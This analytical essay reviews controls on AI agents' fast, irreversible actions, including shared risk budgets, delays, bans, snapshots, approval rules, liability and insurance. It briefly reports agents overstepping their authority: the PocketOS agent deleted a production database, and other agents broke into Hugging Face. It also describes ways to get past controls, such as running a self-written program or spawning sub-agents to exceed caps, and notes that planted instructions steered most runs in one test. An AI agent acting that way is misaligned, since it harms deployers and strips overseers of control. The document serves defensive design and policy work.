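Caps on individual orders can fail to limit total spending even when no one tries to evade them. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents, each able to place orders of up to $50,000. The company was willing to risk $250,000 in unrecoverable spending. When a warning of rising prices gave all the agents a reason to buy at once, every order stayed within its cap, but the total exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that limit.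 With ten agents, the individual caps were enough. With 1,000, the total reached 48 times the limit.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose one shared risk limit for the whole company. Before each order goes out, software outside the agents estimates how much of the money the company might fail to recover. It blocks the order if the running total of these possible losses would exceed $250,000. None of the 300 runs exceeded the limit. The simulated attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces got all of it past the individual caps, but only $459,000 past the shared limit, however small the pieces were.

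An emergency stop that halted all the agents once the observed loss reached $250,000 did worse than the shared account, which, unlike the stop, doesn't depend on response time. With instant information, the final loss was 3% over the limit. When the information lagged by 50 of the simulation's time steps, the loss was 2.2 times the limit.

A shared account only covers agents whose total spending someone can track. A company can do this for its own accounts and agents, but no single bank sees what an agent sends through other banks. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that interactions between different organisations' agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

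### Compulsory delays

A delay lengthens the time before an action causes harm, so an ordinary response can become fast enough to prevent it. If the bank held each runaway payment for ten minutes, the company's three-minute response would stop all 360 before any money left. Honest suppliers would receive their money ten minutes later, and hardly any would notice.

Delayed deletion uses the same principle, and like other limits it has to cover every way of deleting data. The PocketOS agent was able to delete the database through a request from a program because Railway's delay didn't cover those requests.

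A delay helps only if someone uses it to check the action. The owner would probably learn that the invoice was forged only when the real supplier complained weeks later, and no bank could hold every payment that long. Banks therefore tend to reserve long holds for suspicious payments. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This gives them time to contact the customer, but they first have to notice something suspicious.

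Delaying some actions, such as emergency braking or cutting off an attacker, is also dangerous. A deployer should exempt such actions from delays, but make sure an agent can't get the exemption just by calling its action urgent.

### Bans on a class of action

A ban is useful when an agent needs a powerful tool but never needs to use it in certain ways. In OpenParallax, the working version of Fokou's design, fixed rules forbid the agent from reading the folder that usually holds a user's login keys, but it can read other files. The software applies such rules in under a millisecond.

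Bans fail when the harmful action takes a form the rule doesn't describe. Fokou acknowledges that OpenParallax checks the command that runs a program but not the program's contents. An agent could write a harmful program to a file, which looks like an ordinary edit, and then run it. He suggests stricter checks on programs the agent wrote itself.

*POLAR* (2026) describes a broader approach that doesn't require listing every dangerous command. Before a tool call, software searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse it, and rejects the call if it isn't reversible enough. However, the tested version checks that sequence against the state before the call and doesn't fully simulate the state after it, so it may approve a call that would itself prevent the reversal from working.

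Fokou tested OpenParallax by sending 280 harmful actions straight to the checking program, as if an attacker already controlled the model. In its default setting, the program blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate actions. The strictest setting blocked all 280 but also 18 of the 50 legitimate ones. These results probably overstate how well OpenParallax would handle new attacks, because Fokou found gaps during testing, added rules to close them and then reported the improved scores.

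Only 43 of the 280 blocks came from fixed rules. Trained classifiers, pattern matching and a second language model accounted for nearly all the rest. The agent can't override any of these checks, but most of them rely on judgement and can be wrong. Fixed rules are more predictable but cover fewer cases.

### The irreversibility budget

Checks on single actions can miss harm that builds up over many small ones. Sahoo's "irreversibility budget" for military agents addresses this by giving each action a score from 0, for something fully reversible such as reading a database, to 1, for something fully irreversible such as transmitting an authorisation to fire a weapon. The total is:

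irreversibility used = score of action 1 + score of action 2 + … + score of the latest action

A commander sets the budget for each mission. When the total reaches that budget, the agent must stop until a person authorises it to continue. The agent must also present its planned actions and how much of the budget they would use. In Sahoo's illustrative mission, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5.0 but share a group budget of 25.0, so the group could have to stop before any drone had used up its own budget.

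An office agent with a budget of 2.0 might use it as follows. The scores are invented:

| Action | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Edits ten draft documents | 10 × 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Overwrites a shared spreadsheet | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Emails a customer | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Deletes an old backup | 0.3 | 2.0 |

The agent now has to stop. A manager who looks at the list may notice that the backup is gone and tell the agent not to touch the live database until there is a new backup.

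The method assumes that somebody can score actions in advance, but the right score can depend on the situation. The 0.3 for the backup is reasonable while the live database is intact but far too low if the next step might corrupt it. Waghmare and Sufi found a similar problem in Git, which programmers use to keep earlier versions of their code. The documented way to undo a saved change worked in ordinary cases, but when the user was partway through combining two versions, it lost the record of that unfinished work.

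People also disagree about the scores. The developers of many agent tools declare whether each tool only reads data or can destroy it. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these declarations into their own five classes of reversibility, the results differed from their registry for 118 of 481 tools. For 61 of those, the difference determined whether the agent would need approval. Nobody has verified either set of labels, so it is unclear which is better.

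Adding the scores is harder to justify than setting them. An agent with a budget of 2.0 could delete the company's only database, an action scored at 1.0, and keep working. Under Sahoo's summing rule alone, an agent with a budget of 5.0 could authorise five weapon releases before it had to pause. Yet forty edits to draft documents would needlessly halt the office agent. The most serious actions therefore need their own approval rule, with the budget as an additional check on the less serious ones.

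Mohammadi and Bindschaedler partly avoid this by measuring risk in money. Their simulation counts 52% of each order's value against a $250,000 limit, because in 95% of cases the company would lose no more than that share. A $15,000 order uses $7,800 of the limit, and an order ten times as large uses ten times as much. This works for purchases, but how to price a leaked medical record is much less clear.

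Even correct prices can add up to the wrong total when losses are related. The 52% charge assumes that the company usually gets back about three-quarters of what it spends. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a shock that cut this to a quarter for all the agents' orders at once. The shared account then exceeded the true limit in 59% of runs, while its own records showed no problem. Agents tend to act alike. In recorded tests where many runs met the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same outside action.

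Overcharging is easier to notice than undercharging, because it blocks legitimate orders and somebody complains. When the software charges half of what it should, the company exceeds its limit in 32% of runs without any warning. Whoever sets scores or prices should therefore err on the high side.

### Snapshots and staged effects

*Revisable by Design* argues that how much of an agent's work people can undo depends on the tools it uses. If a deployer replaces a tool that erases files with one that moves them to a bin, every deletion becomes easier to undo without any change to the model.

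Snapshots apply this idea to existing tools. Before OpenParallax overwrites or deletes a file or changes a setting, it saves a complete copy where the agent can't alter it. If the change turns out to be wrong, the user can restore the copy with a command. By default the system keeps 100 snapshots for up to 30 days, so if an agent damaged 500 files before anyone noticed, the earliest copies might already be gone.

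Fokou claims that nothing within the system's control is truly irreversible, but he admits that many important effects are outside its control. Restoring a snapshot can't recall an email, withdraw a published message or reverse what another company has done in response to a request. He recommends human approval for such actions, so the deployer still needs approval for many of the actions that people most want to be able to undo.

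In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the system must confirm that it has saved a snapshot of the earlier state before the action goes ahead. If it can't, it treats the action as irreversible and asks for approval. As with the edited text files, restoring a database could erase later work. A safeguard prevented this by checking for later changes and refusing the restore when it found them.

The alternative for effects outside the system is to hold them back. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent change local data but holds its outgoing effects until it finishes. The system then checks the whole set of actions against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the deployer's policies. If the actions pass, the system releases the effects; otherwise it discards them and restores the local data. An agent could prepare 50 payments this way, and the system could reject all of them before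 any money moved.

This can't help once the effects have gone out, and it doesn't suit tasks where the agent needs a reply to continue. An agent negotiating with a supplier, for example, has to send the first email to get an answer. The check could also pass the forged invoice, since paying a supplier is what the owner intended.

Staged release limits the damage from actions that affect many people. The agent applies a change to a small group, waits to see whether problems appear, and extends it if none do. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers and withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million machines. Sending it to 1% of them first would have crashed about 85,000, and the company could have stopped there. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases for such updates. The method works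 when harm appears quickly and grows with the number of people affected, so it doesn't help with a single confidential email sent to the wrong person.

Rolling back the agent itself can cause new harm. If a deployer restores the invoice agent to its state before it paid a supplier, the agent loses its record of the payment and may send it again. *Always-On Agents* identifies duplicated effects as a known failure of long-running agents and recommends linking each outside effect to the records that justified it. A payment system that keeps its own list of paid invoices could reject the duplicate.

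### Costs and evidence

Most of these measures make agents slower or less useful. OpenParallax's classifiers and its second language model each took about two seconds to check a typical action. That delay is trivial before a bank transfer, but 1,000 such checks add more than half an hour to a task. Fokou attributes most of the classifiers' delay to his current software and expects to reduce it.

The larger drawback is that hard limits also block legitimate work. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's shared account allowed only 14% of the orders that the agents wanted to place during the rush to buy. Some of the blocked orders may have been good purchases. Once the agents had used up the budget, the account also blocked routine orders until the next period. An attacker could deliberately use up a budget to stop a company's agents from working.

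Letting a person authorise exceptions recovered most of the lost activity. With up to 50 exceptions per period, 93% of the orders after the rush went through, and the company's potential losses rose by $75,000. But somebody has to judge those requests, which may bring back approval fatigue. If the limits are too strict, staff may raise them or switch them off, as many users of coding agents have done with approval prompts.

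Restricted permissions and spending caps have been used in computing and banking for decades. The newer ideas have much less support. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested shared budgets only in simulation, with prices they constructed. Sahoo illustrates the military budget with an invented mission and acknowledges that its measures still need calibration. Fokou measured how often OpenParallax blocks harmful actions but reports no test of whether its snapshots restore what an agent has damaged. Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery only on small, made-up files and databases.

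Researchers could fill part of this gap by rerunning the 286 authorisation tasks with permissions, caps and delays switched on. They could then count how many forbidden actions each limit prevents and how many legitimate tasks it blocks.

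## Do such actions need limits or approval however good the monitoring is?

Hard limits and approval requirements slow agents down and block some legitimate work, so a company that already monitors its agents closely may wonder whether it needs them. The argument that it does goes as follows:

1. An agent can complete some harmful actions before anyone can respond.
2. Nobody can repair some of this harm at a cost, and within a time, that those affected could bear.
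3. The threat of penalties does not reliably prevent it.
4. Oversight that lets an agent act first can only reduce harm by stopping the action, repairing the damage or deterring the people responsible.
5. Therefore, reliable prevention has to come before the action, as a hard limit or an approval requirement.

The argument applies only to actions that are both fast and irreversible. Even for those, someone who accepts all the premises still has to judge whether the harm is bad enough to justify the effort of checking. An agent that sends a thank-you note to the wrong supplier has done something fast and irreversible, but hardly anyone would want to approve every thank-you note to prevent it.

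### How many actions are both fast and irreversible?

The PocketOS deletion supports the first premise. One request did all the damage, so a better monitor would have helped only if it had caught an earlier sign of trouble, such as the agent picking up a token unrelated to its task. The premise is much weaker for attacks with many steps, which give more warning. OpenAI says its improved monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

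Software can read every request before it goes out and block the bad ones, fast enough to stop even a nine-second deletion. This is a form of pre-approval, because an independent check has to allow the action. A defender of monitoring who relies on such software therefore accepts that these actions need approval, and disagrees only about whether a person or a program should do the checking.

Deaths clearly can't be undone, and neither can leaks of secrets to the wrong people. But many well-known incidents were either reversible or slow enough to stop. Replit's customer and PocketOS got their data back. Hugging Face couldn't undo the copying of its source code, but that attack lasted 46 hours and followed weeks of warning signs, so it wasn't too fast to stop.

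The clearest cases of fast, irreversible harm are the Patriot shootdowns and Knight Capital's trading losses, neither of which involved an agent based on a language model. For today's agents, the argument for limits or approval depends more on what they can do with their tools than on a record of such harm. That record is probably incomplete, since a company whose agent emails a confidential file to the wrong customer has little reason to publicise it.

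### When liability works and when safety rules work better

Penalties can prevent a fast, irreversible action only by changing what people do beforehand. A company that expects to pay heavily for a deleted database may decide not to give its agent permission to delete one. So even if the third premise is false and penalties deter reliably, the action still needs a limit, but the law could leave companies to choose it themselves.

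Economists have studied this choice for accidents in general. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares making people pay for harm afterwards with imposing safety rules in advance, and identifies four factors that decide which works better:

| Factor | Liability works better when | Safety rules work better when |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of the risk** | The people running the activity understand it better than a regulator | The regulator understands it better |
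| **Ability to pay** | They could pay for all the harm they might cause | The harm could exceed everything they own |
| **Chance of a lawsuit** | Victims can find and sue whoever is responsible | Those responsible would probably escape |
| **Administrative costs** | Harm is rare, so there are few cases to settle | Checking compliance costs less than settling claims |

A deployer usually knows its own systems better than any regulator does, which favours liability. But PocketOS didn't know that its token could delete production data. A penalty may give a company a reason to look for such dangers, but it can't make the company guard against one it hasn't noticed. Administrative costs also tend to favour liability, because safety rules cost money every day, while lawsuits arise only after something goes wrong.

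A small company can run an agent that moves or destroys far more than the company is worth, so it might be unable to pay for the harm. This favours safety rules over relying on lawsuits. The chance of a lawsuit also varies, because victims don't always know whose agent harmed them. PocketOS knew immediately whose agent had deleted its data, but Hugging Face didn't know for days whom it could have sued.

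Visibility makes lawsuits more likely to succeed, and it can teach regulators about the risks. It does nothing for a deployer's ability to pay.

Shavell concludes that liability should be the main control on ordinary accidents, while the law should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. By the same reasoning, liability is enough for an agent that mislabels support tickets, but an agent that orders DNA needs rules set in advance.

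### A deterrence example with perfect attribution

Suppose investigators always identify the operator of a harmful agent, and courts always order the operator to pay for all the damage. An operator worth $50 million is considering an action that would earn it $1 million but has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm.

- **Expected harm:** 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million.
- **Expected penalty:** 1% of $50 million, or $0.5 million, because the operator can't pay more than it has.
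- **Expected profit:** $1 million minus $0.5 million, or $0.5 million.

An operator that cares only about its expected profit goes ahead, even though the expected harm is ten times what it earns. Raising the penalty to $10 billion doesn't change its decision, because it would still lose only $50 million. Economists call such an operator "judgment-proof". The expected penalty would exceed the $1 million gain only if the operator were worth more than $100 million.

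The operator also has too little reason to take precautions. A $2 million safeguard that cut the risk from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the expected harm by $9 million but the operator's expected penalty by only $450,000, so the operator wouldn't buy it.

Asking the operator to approve the action wouldn't help either, because the operator would say yes. Approval by the user or deployer protects them against actions they don't want, such as paying a forged invoice, but it doesn't protect other people from actions the user or deployer wants. Someone else, such as a bank, an insurer or a regulator, has to approve those actions or set a hard limit on them.

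Real operators care about more than expected profit. A founder may fear bankruptcy far more than its effect on expected profit would justify, or may fear prison, which doesn't depend on how much money she has. But criminal law usually requires intent or serious carelessness, and an operator that takes a 1% risk may be guilty of neither. People may also ignore a 1% risk.

The example shows that perfect attribution can fail to deter, but not how often it does. A large bank or AI company could pay for most of the harm agents are known to have caused so far, so the third premise is weaker for them than for a start-up with little to lose.

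### Compulsory insurance and damages for near misses

Mandatory insurance can deter a judgment-proof operator. If the law required $1 billion of cover, an insurer would have to charge at least $10 million to break even on this action, so the operator would give it up if it earned only $1 million.

Insurance also lets worthwhile actions go ahead, whereas a ban would stop them too. If the same action earned $5 million, the operator could spend $2 million on the safeguard to reduce the expected harm to $1 million, pay a $1 million premium, and still make $2 million.

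This works only if the premium falls when the operator takes precautions, so the insurer needs to know which precautions the operator has taken. An insurer would probably ask for narrow permissions, spending caps and tested backups before lowering the premium. The operator would then accept limits in advance, through an insurance contract instead of a regulation.

An insurer may also be unable to pay, particularly if one fault in a widely used model causes losses for thousands of customers at once. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to the risk they pose. The main difficulty is setting the charge, because there is no long record of AI catastrophes to base it on.

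*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) examines the precedent of nuclear power, where insurance seems to add to safety rules without replacing them. US reactor operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but they also need a licence before running a reactor.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been a catastrophe, so the operator would pay for the risk while it still had the money to do so.

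In the example, the expected penalty for the catastrophe itself is only $0.5 million, which leaves $9.5 million of the expected harm unpaid. If half of all such actions end in a near miss, an extra penalty of $19 million for each near miss makes up the difference, and the operator can afford that. If only one in ten does, the extra penalty would have to be $95 million, which is more than the operator can pay, so it is judgment-proof again. The proposal therefore works only if near misses are common enough and somebody notices them.

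*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* raises several objections to Weil's plan. It would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. Smaller harms that reliably indicate a catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Courts and juries would have to estimate how closely such harms are related to the risk, so developers would have only a vague idea of which precautions to take. A price set in advance would give them clearer guidance, but only if someone could calculate it.

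### The value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a different reason to be careful with irreversible actions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), they considered whether to develop a natural area when the benefits are uncertain. Development rules out preserving the area later. Waiting keeps both options open, which is valuable when people expect to learn more, and a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out that value.

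Suppose an agent proposes deleting an old archive to save $60,000 in storage costs. There is a 5% chance that the company will need the archive for a lawsuit, in which case losing it would cost $1 million. Keeping the archive for another month costs $1,000, and by then the company's lawyers will know whether the company needs it.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Delete now** | $60,000 − 5% of $1 million | $10,000 |
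| **Wait a month, then decide** | 95% of $60,000 − $1,000 | $56,000 |

Deleting the archive immediately looks worthwhile on its own, but waiting is worth $46,000 more. This holds even if the company isn't especially cautious, as long as it can act on what it learns.

If the lawyers had nothing more to learn, waiting would cost $1,000 and bring no benefit. An approval request likewise gives people time to learn more, but a user who approves it without reading it gains nothing from the wait.

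Arrow and Fisher's reasoning also applies only when waiting keeps both options open, so it isn't a reason to wait when the delay would itself cause permanent harm.

### How much human control to require

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, take the most restrictive position. At the lowest of their five levels of autonomy, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, the model chooses which available functions to run and when. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can do this "beyond predefined constraints", and argue that it could override human control.

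They reviewed agent products and research to compare benefits and risks for values such as accuracy, safety and privacy. They concluded from this review that risks to people increase as users give up control. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control, though they say the balance of risk and benefit also depends on the task and on what the people involved actually do.

The review gives plausible reasons why risk should increase with autonomy but doesn't measure how much it does. Its autonomy levels also don't closely match how much harm an agent could do. An agent with a ready-made payment tool is below the top level, yet it could empty a bank account. A coding agent that writes and runs its own programs is at the top level, but on an isolated computer it might do no harm. If Mitchell and colleagues use "predefined constraints" to mean hard limits that the agent can't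 waive, they are mainly objecting to agents without such limits.

In the 2026 paper on oversight, which has the same two lead authors, Mitchell and colleagues still regard human oversight as critical, because testing can't cover every sequence of actions an agent might take. But they also argue that overseeing agents wears down the skills it requires, which makes it harder to rely on the human control they recommend. Their remedies, such as rotating staff and designing interfaces that help reviewers concentrate, would make approval more reliable but not infallible. Their argument is therefore also a reason to add a hard limit for the gravest actions.

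Anthropic argued in its February 2026 study that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and doesn't require people to approve every action. It thinks it is too early for regulators to prescribe how people and agents should interact, and that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would prefer regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and step in.

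Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Frequent intervention therefore isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight, although better models could explain both changes. Anthropic also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. In fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, people may be slower to let agents run unsupervised.

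Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in opposing rules that would slow them down. But its position doesn't rule out selective approval. In a separate explanation of its permission settings, Anthropic gives the example of a user who always lets Claude read her calendar but requires approval before it sends an invitation. It also recommends that users approve the whole plan at the start of a long task.

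A plan can't protect the user from a step that isn't in it, though. The PocketOS agent, for example, improvised its deletion in response to a problem with its credentials. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

Intervening in a fast, irreversible action matters only before the action runs, so Anthropic's principle, applied consistently, requires a check in advance for these actions. Anthropic's position differs from the argument for limits and approval mostly on whether the law should specify the check and how many other actions it should cover.

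Chan and colleagues present visibility as a foundation for governing agents. It would help regulators judge whether existing rules work, revise them and hold the right people responsible. They think the amount of information collected should increase with the risk, and suggest that agents trading in financial markets might need to be monitored at least as strictly as human traders. Visibility is compatible with limits and approval, since a regulator needs to know what agents do before it can decide which actions to restrict.

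They also argue that relying on a stop button is risky because stopping an agent may cause other systems to fail or put the user at a competitive disadvantage, so the user may hesitate even after noticing a problem. With a limit set in advance, the user doesn't have to make that decision during an emergency.

None of the three positions supports monitoring alone for the most dangerous actions.

### What developers document

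Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked at what developers and researchers disclose about the controls on agents. They examined 63 public documents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each document, they recorded how clearly it described several controls:

| Control | Clear | Partial | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
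|---|---|---|---|
| **Traces of what the agent did** | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| **A checkpoint before a consequential action** | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| **A check independent of the agent** | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| **A way to recover from a bad action** | 2 | 38 | 23 |

The standards were fairly strict. A general statement that a human was "in the loop" counted as partial unless the document specified when the person stepped in and for which actions. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, because a retry doesn't repair anything outside the system.

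The size of the gap depends on these standards. If partial descriptions also count, 60 documents cover traces, 46 cover checkpoints and 40 cover recovery. Most of the documents therefore mention some form of checkpoint or recovery but omit the details needed to judge whether it could prevent or repair harm.

The figures don't measure how many agents have these controls. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that described agents in detail, so the sample isn't representative, and companies may have safeguards they don't publish. One person did most of the coding, and no independent second coder checked the judgements. Research papers may also leave out recovery because they are about something else. But the 17 other documents showed a similar pattern, with clear traces in nine, a clear checkpoint in one and clear recovery in none.

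Shi and DiFranzo argue that a detailed record can give a false impression of accountability. Users learn what happened only when they can no longer change it, and then have to prove that something went wrong. Shi and DiFranzo want more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair. In their example, the customer should see the exact itinerary, final price and restrictions before the agent buys a nonrefundable airline ticket.

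They also point out that the person who authorises an agent may not be the person it harms. If an agent cancels a stranger's booking, the stranger has no access to the agent or its records and may not even know that an agent was involved, so she would struggle to challenge the cancellation. Requiring the user's approval doesn't solve this, since the user may be happy with the cancellation.

### Objections to limits and approval

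A regulator may know too little to set sensible limits. Suppose a compulsory delay on deletions costs every company $20,000 a year. The delay prevents $100,000 of expected losses at a company with poor backups, but only $5,000 at a company with good ones. If there is one company of each kind, the rule produces a net gain of $65,000. If there are ten companies with good backups for every one with poor backups, it produces a net loss of $70,000 for each such group of eleven.

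Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring an effective limit and letting each company choose the details. That approach also failed at Knight Capital, which was subject to such a rule but had no effective limit on the router that caused its losses. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), finds that it is generally best to use liability and safety rules together, because each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. For agents, a rule could set a minimum that even a judgment-proof company must meet, and liability would give companies that know they are unusually risky a reason to do more.

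Waiting for approval can also cause irreversible harm. If an agent protecting a hospital's network detects an intruder copying patient records, the intruder can keep copying them while the agent waits for a person to respond. The hospital could let the agent disconnect the affected computer immediately, because staff can reconnect it later, but require approval before the agent erases anything. If disconnecting the computer would endanger a patient, the hospital needs to decide in advance which risk is worse, or install an automatic protective system designed for that situation.

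This objection counts against requiring human approval for every irreversible action, but much less against hard limits, because withholding a permission from the agent doesn't make anyone wait for approval. A badly chosen limit can still block an urgent action, so a deployer has to consider emergencies when setting it.

Limits also depend on monitoring. For example, an agent with a spending cap can exceed it in total by creating sub-agents that each have their own allowance. Chan and colleagues note that there is no established method for determining when an agent has created sub-agents. A company also needs monitoring to notice when staff switch off its limits.

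Limits also make monitoring more useful. If an agent tries to delete a database without permission, the refused request gives the company a warning before any harm occurs. Without the limit, the company would get its first warning only when the database was deleted.

The hardest objection to answer is that rules for deployers, however strict, can't control someone who runs an agent privately and intends to cause harm. A criminal with a downloaded model can switch off its logs, ignore any approval requirement and remove whatever limits came with it. Penalties may not deter him if he doesn't expect to be caught.

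Companies whose services the criminal needs can still impose limits. A bank can cap transfers from his account, and a DNA supplier can refuse his order. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power could help identify large deployments, since thousands of agents use a noticeable amount of it. That would miss a small operation on his own computers. He could also look for a bank or supplier with weaker checks. If he finds one, or attacks a system directly, potential victims have to rely on their own access controls and on backups the agent can't reach.
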